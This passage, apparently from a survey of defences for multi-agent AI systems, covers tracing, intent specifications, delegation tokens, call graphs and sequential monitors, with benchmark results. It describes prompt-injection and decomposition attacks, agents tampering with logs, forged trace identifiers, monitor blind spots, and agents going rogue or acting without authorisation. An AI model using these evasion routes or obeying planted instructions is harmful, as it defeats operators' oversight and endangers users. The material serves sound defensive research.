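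AgentSight then has to work out which model reply led to which action. It traces processes back through their parent processes to the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply appears in the action. A second language model assesses whether the joined record looks like an attack. AScope, Cai and colleagues' detector, also combines agent logs with operating-system events, matching them by time and standardised names.

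Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code on three programming jobs, running each job three times with AgentSight and three times without:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. An agent's running time varies between runs because the model writes something different each time, so three runs are too few to measure differences this small precisely. Still, the results suggest that the recording adds little enough time to be left on.

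To test detection, the researchers asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a planted command. The agent followed the command and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured every step from fetching the page to sending the file, and reduced 521 raw events to 37. The second model rated the sequence as an attack with high confidence. The test covered one attack and no harmless runs, so it gives no false-positive rate. The researchers also recorded six coding agents working together, which produced 3,153 events even after joining. They used that record to find delays between the agents, not attacks.

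Zheng and colleagues go too far in calling the points where AgentSight collects data tamper-proof. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch the recorder off, and a program with its own encryption code would bypass the library that AgentSight reads from. The operating system also can't show what happens inside a remote service. In the staff mailing, Google's servers send the messages, and the company's machines hold only the request to send them.

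These recorders work best together. If the operating system's log shows that an agent's process contacted an unfamiliar server but the framework's log has no matching tool call, the mismatch itself is worth investigating.

### Influence that bypasses messages

Trace identifiers travel with messages, but one agent can influence another without sending it a message. Narayan and colleagues recount a case that the security researcher Johann Rehberger documented. A prompt injection took over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and made it write a malicious entry into the MCP configuration of Claude Code, another coding agent. The next time Claude Code started, it loaded and executed the entry.

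Even if both agents had kept perfect traces, nothing would have connected the two. Copilot's trace would end with a change to a file, and Claude Code's would begin with a new session. To connect them, the recorder has to log which event last wrote the file and which version Claude Code loaded. Comparing *hashes*, short fingerprints computed from the file's contents, is enough to confirm that the written and loaded versions match. A recorder in the operating system is well placed to do this if it covers both programs.

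Each item in shared notes, databases and an agent's long-term memory also needs to keep the trace identifier of the event that wrote it, so that a later session that reads the item can record where it came from. Programs that an agent starts on the same machine may not receive the trace identifiers. In 2026, OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise a method of passing them through *environment variables*, the settings that a program receives when it starts.

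### Other causes of incomplete traces

When another organisation runs one of the agents, the trace identifier that agent sends may be false. The identifier is plain text with no signature, so a malicious sender could attach its requests to somebody else's trace or use a new identifier for every request. A careful operator starts its own trace for outside requests and records the incoming identifier only as an unverified claim.

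When agents run on different machines, differences between their clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. If the third agent's clock were three seconds slow, the log could show the messages going out before the lookup that supplied the addresses. An error of that size would also prevent matching events across machines by looking for timestamps within half a second of each other. Parent identifiers help establish the order without relying on clocks, because a handoff always starts before the work it causes. For events under the same parent, the agent that started them can number them in order.

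Parallel work is harder to trace. Suppose the planning agent runs two lookups at once, one for a staff newsletter and one for the attacker, and a mailing follows. Both lookups have the same parent, so the parent identifiers don't show which one supplied the addresses, and the defender has to compare the lookup results with the recipients. When an agent merges several results, a single parent field can't record them all, but OpenTelemetry lets a span include *links* to other spans. A tool server can't tell parallel jobs apart by connection, because MCP clients may send requests from unrelated conversations over the same connection.

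Busy services often save storage by keeping only a random sample of their traces. If a company keeps 10% and decides independently for each trace, an attack spread over four traces has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept in full. Sampling is fine for finding slow servers, but detecting split attacks requires at least a short record of every event.

An attacker may also alter the log. An agent that can run commands may be able to edit log files on its own machine, so the recorder should send each event straight to storage that the agents can't change. A *hash chain* makes later changes visible. If eᵢ is the i-th event and H is the function that computes the fingerprint, the recorder stores

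hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ combined with eᵢ)

with each event. Changing an old event changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator has to keep a recent hash somewhere else. The chain also can't reveal an event that the recorder never received.

Finally, a complete trace contains a lot of private data. The record of the staff mailing would contain employees' addresses and the text of company email, and other traces would contain passwords, so the log becomes worth stealing. One option is to store hashes instead of the data. The sample code in MCP Server Security Standard's *MCP-LOG-01 — Comprehensive Audit Logging*, a community draft, records each call's time, user, tool and result, but only a shortened hash of its arguments.

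In the staff mailing, the lookup and the outgoing messages involve the same addresses but have different arguments, so hashing all the arguments together would hide the connection. Hashing each address separately would preserve the match, but anyone with a staff list could then compute the same hashes and identify the people, unless the recorder mixes in a secret key. An investigator can't recover the instruction planted in the original email from a hash, so the operator still needs to keep the full text of outside content for a limited time and restrict who can open it.

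## Stating the permitted task and carrying it across handoffs

Even a complete trace of the staff mailing shows only what the agents did. To tell whether the address lookup was a violation, a defender also needs a record of what the company wanted done. An *intent specification* is a checkable statement of the goals, resources and limits that the user or operator has authorised. *Intent tracking* is the comparison of the agents' actions with this specification at each step and across handoffs.

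There are three main ways to make intent checkable. A language model can read the user's own words and judge whether each action fits them. A person or a model can turn those words into a specification with separate fields. Or the operator can issue grants, which are permissions that ordinary software enforces without using a model.

### Judging actions by the user's words

Most safety filters look for harm, but *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether an action serves the user's task. This suits split attacks, because a step can look harmless and still have nothing to do with the task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the preparation steps of one dish on a menu, and a planted line in the menu's footer tells the agent to add instructions and costs for every other dish. The user didn't ask for these additions, but they contain nothing harmful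 for a filter to detect.

Task Shield uses a language model to extract the instructions from each message. Instructions from the user go on a list of tasks. The model then scores every other instruction, and every tool call the agent proposes, from 0 to 1 against each task on the list. If the scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation and a reminder of the user's goals. Preparatory steps can pass. For example, checking which rooms are free scores high when the user has asked for a meeting room.

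Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with instructions planted in the data. The strongest attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and 2.1% of the time with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent completed 69.8% of user tasks with Task Shield, up from 50.1% without it. These are good results, but they come from one run per case with an old model, and the attacks weren't designed to fool the checker. The checking model also reads the attacker's text, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to it. The extra model calls cost enough to limit their experiments to one benchmark.

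Meta's *AlignmentCheck* works similarly but compares the whole trace of an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective. The checking model's prompt includes a few worked examples. AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards that Meta uses in production, although Meta described AlignmentCheck itself as still experimental. Cai and colleagues later used AlignmentCheck as a baseline for AScope.

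Both tools depend on the user making a specific request. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who says "Complete my to-do list tasks." The list, which a tool returns as text, includes an electricity bill and some groceries, and these rightly become part of the task. If an outsider can add an item to the list, the checker cannot use the user's request to distinguish it from the others. The staff-mailing example has the same problem, because almost any request in an email could count as work for the planning agent to organise.

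### Writing the task down as fields

With a structured specification, someone has to settle these questions earlier. AScope uses a model to write one at the start of each session that lists the permitted goals, the resources in scope and any explicit constraints. According to Cai and colleagues, the specification is based on the user's first request and the agent's declared plan, and a user can replace it with a template.

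Basing the specification on the agent's plan is risky. If the planning agent declares its plan after reading the malicious email, the specification may list the staff mailing as permitted. Even without malicious influence, a plan can include more access than the task requires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If the agent picks the outside service, every permission in its plan is necessary to carry out that plan, even though the agent could prepare the report without the larger dataset or the outside service.

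Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, instead requires whoever starts the session to declare the specification, so the model can't infer or change it later. It holds a written objective, permitted resources, permitted actions and explicit prohibitions, which override everything else. For the company's inbox task, a specification along these lines, with some numerical limits added, might be:

| Field | Content (invented) |
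|---|---|
| Goal | Pass each request in this morning's mail to the colleague responsible |
| Resources | The inbox and individual entries in the staff directory |
| Actions | Read mail, look up an address, send an internal message |
| Prohibited | Exporting the staff list |
| Limits | Five lookups and five recipients, until noon |

Software can compare a proposed call with these fields without interpreting the goal. It can also forbid combinations of actions. Muruaga's system records the type of each action in a session, so it can block an external message after the agent has read confidential documents, even if each action is allowed by itself. Forbidding longer sequences catches some thefts in which the data passes through an intermediate file.

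To test the controls independently of the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into AgentDojo runs after the agent's first legitimate call. The controls reduced the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. They reduced the success rate of unauthorised changes, such as a false calendar entry, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's real task, and a specification that permits writing to the calendar, for example, permits the attacker's entry as well as the user's.

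The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. On InjecAgent, another set of planted-instruction attacks, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Muruaga's system also lets through attacks split across sessions, because its history covers only one session.

These controls also blocked legitimate work. The share of user tasks that the agent completed in AgentDojo fell by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because an agent often learns what a job requires only after starting it. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, then having the agent look for a plan within its existing permissions and ask for approval only if it needs more.

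They also separate evidence from authority, which helps in deciding what changes of plan to accept. Suppose a user lets an agent send a report to the company's contact at a partner firm. The agent can learn from a trusted directory that the contact is Alice. But if a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would widen the permission, so someone with the authority to do that has to approve it.

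### Grants that software enforces

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) grants permission for a particular kind of call instead of a whole task. One example grant permits a single bank transfer within 30 seconds, for one of two declared purposes, and only after the agent has checked the balance. The recipient must also be supported by a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the account number appears only in a document that the agent read, the software refuses the transfer. The checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds and don't use a language model.

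On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP cut the success rate of attacks against an agent running GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. Task completion under attack barely changed, but completion in harmless runs fell by 7.2 points. With GPT-4o, 5.1% of attacks still succeeded. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The rest exploited arguments or data fields that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive or untrusted.

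Writing the policy is the largest burden. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the benchmark's tools and descriptions of its user tasks, so they knew the range of honest requests in advance, which a real operator doesn't. Letting a model write the policy saves labour but can make it too strict. Progent, an earlier system they tested with model-written policies, completed 68.0% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 78.4% for AGENTCAP. It often blocked legitimate calls because the policy didn't cover their arguments. People also make mistakes when they write policies. In a customer-service policy, AGENTCAP's analysis tool found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

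Vague requests are also a problem for grants. If a user says "pay whatever is due", the recipient's account number may appear only on the bill. A policy that rejects account numbers taken from bills will block the payment, but accepting them lets a forged bill through. Asking the user to confirm the recipient solves this, but an agent that asks too often isn't much use, and people may start approving requests without reading them.

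### Authority can only narrow

When one agent hands work to another, the receiver's authority for that job must be no wider than the sender's. Muruaga calculates it by intersection. If P is the set of actions the sender may authorise and R is the set the receiver's role allows, the receiver gets

P ∩ R,

and prohibitions from both sides continue to apply. Time limits and budgets can shrink but not grow.

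Here is how the invented specification would pass through the staff-mailing example:

| Agent | What its role allows | What it may do in this job |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Read mail and delegate lookups and messages | Everything in the specification |
| Data | Query any staff record | Look up at most five named colleagues |
| Third | Send internal mail to anyone | Message at most five colleagues |

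The malicious email leads the planning agent to request every employee's address. The data agent's role would normally allow the query, but its authority for this job doesn't, so the software in front of the database refuses it. The software would refuse even if the planning agent wrote in its brief that a director had approved a full export, because it checks the grant and treats the brief as data, which can't create authority.

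The attacker could still use the five permitted lookups and messages, so narrowing reduces the damage here but does not prevent it entirely. It also depends on a narrow specification. If the company had authorised a newsletter to all staff, the same lookup and mailing would be within the limits, and the defender would need to know where the message text came from. A decomposition attack can also stay within the specification, so some defenders track what the combined answers enable instead of the intent behind each request.

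*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) defines the authority along a chain of calls as the intersection of the agents' permissions, meaning the tools that every agent in the chain may use. If the planning agent had no authority over the staff database, the data agent couldn't perform even a legitimate lookup on its behalf. The planning agent therefore needs authority to pass on for every job its sub-agents do, although it also reads mail from strangers. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the planning agent delegate permissions but not use them directly.

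Software also needs a way to decide which of two permissions is narrower. A limit of five lookups is narrower than a limit of ten, but permission to look up "any five employees" and permission to look up "everyone in the finance department" overlap without either containing the other. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that this ordering remains specific to each domain, so somebody has to define it for staff records, payments and so on.

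Restrictions can disappear when one system translates them for another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential issued to the agent grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service then accepts a message to Bob because the credential is genuine and contains no limit on recipients.

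Agents can also exceed the limit on a job while each stays within its own limit. If a user authorises one purchase and the orchestrator gives two agents permission to buy one item each, they can buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the limit before acting. Checking and reserving have to happen in one indivisible step, or both agents could claim the last item. After a timeout, the reservation should stay in place until someone confirms whether the purchase went through.

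### Signed delegation tokens

A tool server needs a way to verify the authority behind a request, especially when the agents belong to different companies. A *delegation token* is a signed record of what one party has allowed another to do. The signature lets the server check who issued the token and whether anyone has changed it. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token names the sender and receiver, the permitted actions, the purpose, the policy limits and an expiry time. Each token also contains a hash of the previous one, so a server can follow the chain back to a human user.

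*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) puts the whole delegation chain in one token that grows with each handoff. In one example, a person's system authorises searching and email, with a budget of $5 for 30 minutes. The orchestrator adds a signed block that lets a research agent search but not send email, sets a budget of $1, and records the reason for the delegation. The search server checks all the signatures and confirms that the second block permits nothing beyond the first. AIP defines how to carry these tokens over MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests.

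*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) compares two ways for an agent to narrow a token. With OAuth Token Exchange, an existing web standard, the agent asks a central server for a more limited token. With token formats called Biscuits and Macaroons, the agent can add restrictions itself without contacting the issuer. AIP uses Biscuits for chains of several agents. Working without a central server is convenient across company boundaries but makes tokens harder to withdraw, so AIP relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour.

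Muruaga points out that OAuth Token Exchange can record a series of acting parties but doesn't require each handoff to reduce their authority. Prakash's claim that the standard leaves no record of the original chain is therefore too strong.

In tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempts to break its rules, including expired tokens, forged signatures and attempts to use a tool outside the delegated scope. Since the format explicitly forbids all of these, the tests mainly show that the code implements the format correctly. AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a two-agent job that took about 2.7 seconds.

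A valid token doesn't show that an agent is using its authority for the right purpose, and AIP leaves misuse within the permitted scope to other defences. Its budgets also limit each token separately and don't track total spending. An orchestrator with $5 could issue ten tokens worth $1 each, and every one would pass the check, so the software running the agents has to track the total.

Every agent in the chain also needs to take part. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. Common standards would help, but they were at an early stage when Prakash compared four drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. No draft combined support for several protocols, a record of the outcome and a way for a token's holder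 to narrow its permissions, and one still had only a placeholder for its authorisation rules.

### Fixing the call graph before a run

An operator can also restrict which agents may call each other. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the set of permitted delegations and handoffs a *control graph*. The operator can declare this graph in advance and still let the agents choose among its routes during the run.

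*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) adds tools to the specification. An agent can use a tool only if the graph explicitly connects them, and the operator can also mark connections as forbidden so that tests check them. *Agentproof* (2026) describes checks that software can run on such a graph before any agent starts, such as whether every route to a sensitive tool passes through an approval step. Their running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

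For the staff mailing, the company could require a person's approval on every route from the staff database to the mail tool. Without that step, a fixed graph wouldn't stop the attack, because the planning agent also calls the data agent and then the third agent in legitimate mailings. The graph would still stop an attacker from bringing in an unexpected agent, such as one that can run code.

A fixed graph works best for repetitive jobs. In *GraphFlow* (2026), an agent picks an approved workflow and fills in details such as the customer's name. If none fits, it can propose a limited edit, which must pass automatic checks before it joins the library of workflows. This lets plans change in a controlled way, but an open-ended request may need a workflow that nobody has written yet.

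### AGATE

AGATE, built by Zhang and colleagues, combines grants with a record of where data came from. It runs in the harness and makes decisions using fixed rules, without a language model. When a call crosses a protected boundary, AGATE checks separately who authorised the action and where its data originated. Both checks matter in the example of the credential copied into a DNS record, because the agent may have permission to read the file and update the record without having permission to publish the file's contents.

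Authority comes from the operator's declarations or from approvals that the harness itself reports. An approval applies to one session and to the exact arguments of the call, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If the agent changes the recipient of a payment, it needs a new approval. An operator that doesn't trust its users can switch off user approvals and rely only on its own declarations.

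In one test scenario, a file in the agent's memory falsely stated that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, AGATE denied the refund request because a statement in a file isn't an approval event. If the operator had broadly declared tools in advance, including the refund tool, only the data check could have stopped the call. Operators who declare every tool in advance to save time therefore lose much of the benefit of grants.

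For the data check, AGATE registers the files, web pages and command outputs that the agent reads. It records where each item is located, stores fingerprints of short stretches of its text, and marks whether it came from outside or the agent wrote it. When a later call would carry data across a boundary, AGATE compares the data with these records and applies the operator's rules about which sources may reach which destinations. The comparison can miss material that has been rewritten.

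The operator also has to draw the boundaries sensibly. If the policy treats all mail between colleagues as internal, AGATE won't check where the text of the staff mailing came from.

A third record, the *effect ledger*, tracks repeated requests by grouping those that act on the same target, such as a file or web address, even if their content differs. A repeated request needs fresh approval, even if an existing grant covers it. This could expose an attacker who makes one large change through many small edits to the same file. Messages to different employees have different targets, though, so the ledger might not connect them. The ledger counts requests that AGATE reviewed and can't confirm that their effects took place.

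The paper's 153 attack-chain records are cases in which the researchers observed an agent carry out or refuse an attack. They include single-step attacks as well as chains, and many of the runs didn't use AGATE. The records provide a useful range of test material, but they don't measure recall.

The results on harmless work are clearer, but not very encouraging. AGATE denied at least one action in 6 of 11 file-processing tasks. The researchers attribute five of the eight denials to legitimate reuse of content and two to false matches on file names. Copying text from one document into another is ordinary office work, but it can look the same as moving stolen data. The researchers didn't measure how many tasks failed because of the denials, and 11 tasks are too few for a precise rate.

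AGATE also stores the reasons for its decisions with the events, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. The researchers ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two platforms. On both platforms, the graph rebuilt from stored events matched the live graph in every scenario. This shows the reconstruction is consistent, but it wouldn't reveal an event the recorder missed, because that event would be absent from both graphs. In the 53 scenarios with a list of expected stages, the records contained 334 of 376 stages on one platform and 328 on the other.

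Zhang and colleagues aim for AGATE to reach the same verdict on a harmful effect however an attacker divides the steps, a property they call *decomposition invariance*. They haven't proved that AGATE has this property, and their experiments don't test it directly. A proper test would keep the policy and the harmful effect fixed while varying the number of steps and their placement across tools and sessions. One reason to expect some verdicts to change is that AGATE has limited storage and can discard the record of a source before the agent uses the data.

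## Monitoring a transcript as it grows

A decomposition attack can stay within a specification, for instance when a user runs a phishing campaign by combining permissions to search the web, write documents and send mail. A *sequential monitor* is a language model, separate from the agent, that reads the trace as it grows and repeatedly scores how suspicious it is. It doesn't need a rule about that particular combination of permissions. When a score first reaches the operator's threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which can stop the agent or alert a person.

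### Three choices

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring. The *view* is the part of the trace that the monitor reads, such as the latest message, the user's requests or the whole conversation. The *cadence* is how often it gives a score. The scoring depends on what the monitor judges, which could be the purpose of the conversation or the agent's latest action. If σₜ is the score after message t, C is the set of messages after which the monitor gives a score, and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

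t* = the smallest t in C for which σₜ ≥ θ.

In the staff-mailing example, a monitor that reads only the user's requests will miss the planted email. A monitor that scores every message could flag the email when it arrives, while one that scores only the agents' messages can't flag anything until the planning agent responds to it.

These choices also affect how much the monitor has to read. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript after each of N equally long messages reads N(N + 1)/2 message-lengths in total. For 30 messages that is 465, compared with 30 for a monitor that reads each message once.

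### The 2025 design

Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues introduced lightweight sequential monitors for decomposition attacks in 2025. Their monitor reads the user's requests but not the agent's replies. After each request, it estimates the probability of a harmful goal from the requests so far and halts the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. The team compared ten models as monitors. According to Pramod and colleagues, a small model with a well-designed prompt performed better and cost much less than reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The prompt either included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

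The test data came from DecomposedHarm, the team's own collection of split tasks. Its agent portion has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones. The harmful sequences contain three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. The team found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made attacks harder to recognise.

Pramod and colleagues reran nine of the team's prompts on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, and got AUCs between 0.84 and 0.96 on decomposition attacks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning wasn't clearly worth the money. It multiplied Gemma's output by 49 to 80 and raised the AUC by at most 0.036. On another model, Qwen3.6, it multiplied output by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUC for all four prompts the researchers tested with and without it.

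The 2025 evaluation gave full credit to any flag raised at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even one on the first request. The data contained only the users' requests, so nobody could check whether a flag came before or after the agent did something harmful.

### The Oxford benchmark

To add the agent's side, Pramod and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford, had Gemma 4 write the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' results. No real tool ran. They also used recorded runs from AgentDojo, cutting each one off around the point where the agent read a planted instruction and having Gemma write the rest. This produced 6,219 traces:

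| Type of trace | Number | What the agent does |
|---|---:|---|
| Decomposition attack | 582 | Carries out the split task |
| Decomposition attack with distractions | 582 | Carries out the split task, with harmless requests in about half the gaps |
| Harmless task | 583 | Carries out an ordinary task of several steps |
| Refused attack | 1,644 | Starts on a split task, then refuses |
| Successful injection | 1,881 | Follows the planted instruction |
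| Failed injection | 947 | Refuses the planted instruction and finishes the user's task |

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on these traces. Fourteen prompted general language models, and three used guard models. Failed injections count as harmless because the agent did nothing wrong.

### The harm window

The *harm window* runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the attacker's goal. If E is the first agent message that commits to a harmful action and X is the tool call that carries out the goal, the window is [E, X]. The phishing trace mentioned earlier has 72 messages, numbered from 0 to 71:

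| Message | Event | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 14 | The agent drafts the phishing email | Early |
| 25 | The agent commits to sending it (E) | In the window |
| 51 | The agent logs in as an employee | In the window |
| 67 | The agent announces that it will send out the stolen data | In the window |
| 68 | The agent sends the data (X) | In the window |
| 71 | The agent reports that it has finished | Late |

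The window doesn't start at the draft because the labelling rules treat a draft as harmless until someone sends it. This window covers 44 messages, but the median is 10 for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections. Injection windows are short because the agent commits to the planted instruction in one message and carries it out in the next.

Pramod and colleagues then measure how often the first flag falls inside the window. Later flags don't count, because in deployment the first one would have ended the run. Recall is therefore the share of attacks first flagged before the window, plus the shares first flagged inside it and after it.

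### Judging content or judging action

Four of the monitors show how the choices affect the results, which are for Gemma 4. The monitor names are descriptive labels. The "quote monitor" below uses one model call to pick out suspicious quotes from the trace and a second to score them without access to the rest of the trace.

| Monitor | Reads | Judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
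| Single-message | The agent's latest message | The action in it | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| Content | The whole conversation | Its overall purpose | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Action | The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Quote | Selected quotes | The agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 0.990 |

The content monitor is the best of the four on decomposition attacks. It is close to random guessing on injections because every injection trace contains a planted instruction, and the monitor finds that malicious text even in the harmless traces, where the agent refused to follow it. It gave the maximum score to 63% of the failed injections, so any threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least 63%.

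The action monitor reads the same malicious text but rates what the agent does next, which is where successful and failed injections differ. Whether a monitor judges requests or actions matters much less on decomposition attacks. The harmless tasks there contain no malicious requests, so either method separates them from the attacks.

The comparison is imperfect because the content monitor scores the transcript after every message and the action monitor only after the agent's. In a second comparison, Pramod and colleagues changed the simplest 2025 prompt to ask about the agent's latest action. The AUC on injections rose from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6, but the new version also included the agent's messages, which the original left out. Still, the action monitor had the higher AUC on injections with all nine models that ran both monitors.

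*StepGuard* (2026) supports the same distinction. Its guard model reports separately whether a trace contains a source of risk and whether the trace is unsafe, because an agent can recognise an attack and handle it correctly. An operator may still want to know that someone planted an instruction, but stopping an agent that ignored it only interrupts the user's work.

Off-the-shelf guard models also did worse on injections than on decomposition attacks. Llama Guard 4's AUC dropped from 0.913 to 0.803, and Qwen3Guard's from 0.897 to 0.634. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour made no difference on injections. Pramod and colleagues attribute the drop to the guards' categories, none of which covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave.

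Small models can handle some of this monitoring. With the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the action monitor's AUC on decomposition attacks was still 0.90. On injections, its AUC fell from 0.98 with the 27-billion-parameter version to 0.81 with the 2-billion-parameter one.

### Where the first flag falls

AUC doesn't measure when a monitor flags a trace. With at most 10% false positives, the action monitor flagged 94% of decomposition attacks, but its first flag fell in the harm window in only 43%. The content monitor flagged 96%, with the first flag in the window in 17%. On injections, the action monitor flagged 99.7%, with the first flag in the window in 95%.

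These timing figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test traces. They also fixed thresholds beforehand, using a separate tenth of the harmless traces. For decomposition attacks, this gave:

| Monitor | In window | Early | Late | Never flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quote | 37.8% | 52.0% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |
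| Single-message | 33.4% | 43.5% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Action | 21.4% | 74.0% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Content | 3.8% | 88.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The action monitor's figure for first flags in the window falls from 43% to 21%, and nearly all its other first flags are early. With a sensitive threshold, the monitor may raise its first flag while the agent is still preparing. A stricter threshold can move the first flag into the window, but the monitor then misses some attacks entirely. The single-message monitor places more flags in the window than the action monitor here, probably because it has no history that could prompt an early flag, but it also misses about a fifth of the attacks.

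Much of the content monitor's poor timing comes from scoring messages other than the agent's. It often flags a user's request one message before the agent commits to it, which counts as early because the window always opens on an agent message. When the researchers counted only its scores on agent messages, its best in-window result rose from 17% to 41%, almost the same as the action monitor's. So on decomposition attacks, it makes little difference whether a monitor judges content or actions, as long as the two kinds score the same messages.

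### Is an early flag a mistake?

Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags, seven from each of three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation for the attack, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. One was a mistake, in which the monitor flagged the agent for reading its operator's own mailbox. The sample is small, but it suggests that most early flags in this benchmark are based on real evidence. Opening the window four messages sooner would raise the action monitor's best result from 43% to 58%, and opening it sixteen messages sooner would raise it to 83%.

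An earlier benchmark treats early flags as false alarms. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested detectors on coding agents that go rogue partway through a legitimate job. A flag earns credit only if it comes at the first rogue step or within the next three. (Pramod and colleagues say that no existing benchmark scores flags against a window labelled on both sides. That is true only in a narrow sense, because StepShield already used a window, with a labelled start and a fixed length.)

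One of StepShield's detectors searched for 847 suspicious text patterns. It flagged 86% of rogue traces, but also 78% of clean ones. Its detections came five steps too soon on average, and only 23% fell in the window, compared with 24% for randomly chosen steps. A language model that judged each step in context flagged 95% of rogue traces and 5.6% of clean ones, and 89% of its detections fell in the window.

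The two benchmarks disagree partly because they contain different attacks. StepShield's agents do legitimate work until they go rogue, so a monitor usually has nothing to detect before then. In a decomposition attack, the user has a harmful goal from the start, and the preparatory steps can reveal it.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite position and rewards a detector for intervening before the first hazardous step. Its detector updates a fixed-size summary of the trace at each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole trace. Before each action runs, the detector predicts the resulting state and estimates both the immediate danger and the risk building up. Each call takes about 25 milliseconds.

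On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe traces and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. Its interventions came an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard. The percentages match 26 of 27 and 1 of 27, so the test set may have been very small. Lin and colleagues had also trained the detector on other traces from the same benchmark. With the same thresholds, it flagged 9.8% to 29.4% of safe traces on three other benchmarks.

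If every early intervention is rewarded, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every trace at the first step. In a milder case from Lin and colleagues' experiments, a version of DreamGuard without the first stage of training intervened early in 63% of unsafe traces on one benchmark, compared with 35% for the full version, but it flagged 92% of safe traces.

A detector can also flag a transcript so early that it's hard to tell what it detected. In an example from *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes the stimulation without authorisation. The score from a detector that reads the model's internal states was already above the threshold when the patient made the request. The detector may have detected a dangerous situation, but the agent hadn't yet done anything and could still have asked the patient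 to see a doctor.

An early flag is therefore useful if it is based on signs that are rare in honest work. The Oxford benchmark only partly tests this, because its harmless traces are ordinary tasks. A company's security team might draft a fake phishing email to train the staff, and an operator can't infer from a 10% false-positive rate on ordinary tasks how often a monitor would flag that team. Operators can also respond to an early flag by asking the user a question, which is much less disruptive than ending the session. DreamGuard similarly holds an action when the evidence is weaker and blocks it when the immediate danger is high.

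### Attacks that the agent refused

Pramod and colleagues made the 1,644 refusal traces to test whether a monitor notices that the agent has declined to do harm. They took 548 decomposition attacks and wrote three versions of each, in which the agent refuses at its first harmful commitment, at the final goal or somewhere in between. Each version is identical to the original attack up to the refusal.

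With Gemma, the action monitor still flagged 47% of the traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful commitment. Across the nine models that had a usable threshold, the figure ranged from 28.5% to 57.5%. Almost all of these flags came during the preparation, before the refusal. The monitor usually gave the refusal itself the lowest possible score.

The content monitor flagged between 82% and 99% of the same traces, and most models gave the refusal message an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10. A refusal often names the suspected harm, such as fraud, and a monitor instructed to rate the purpose of the conversation treats that as confirmation.

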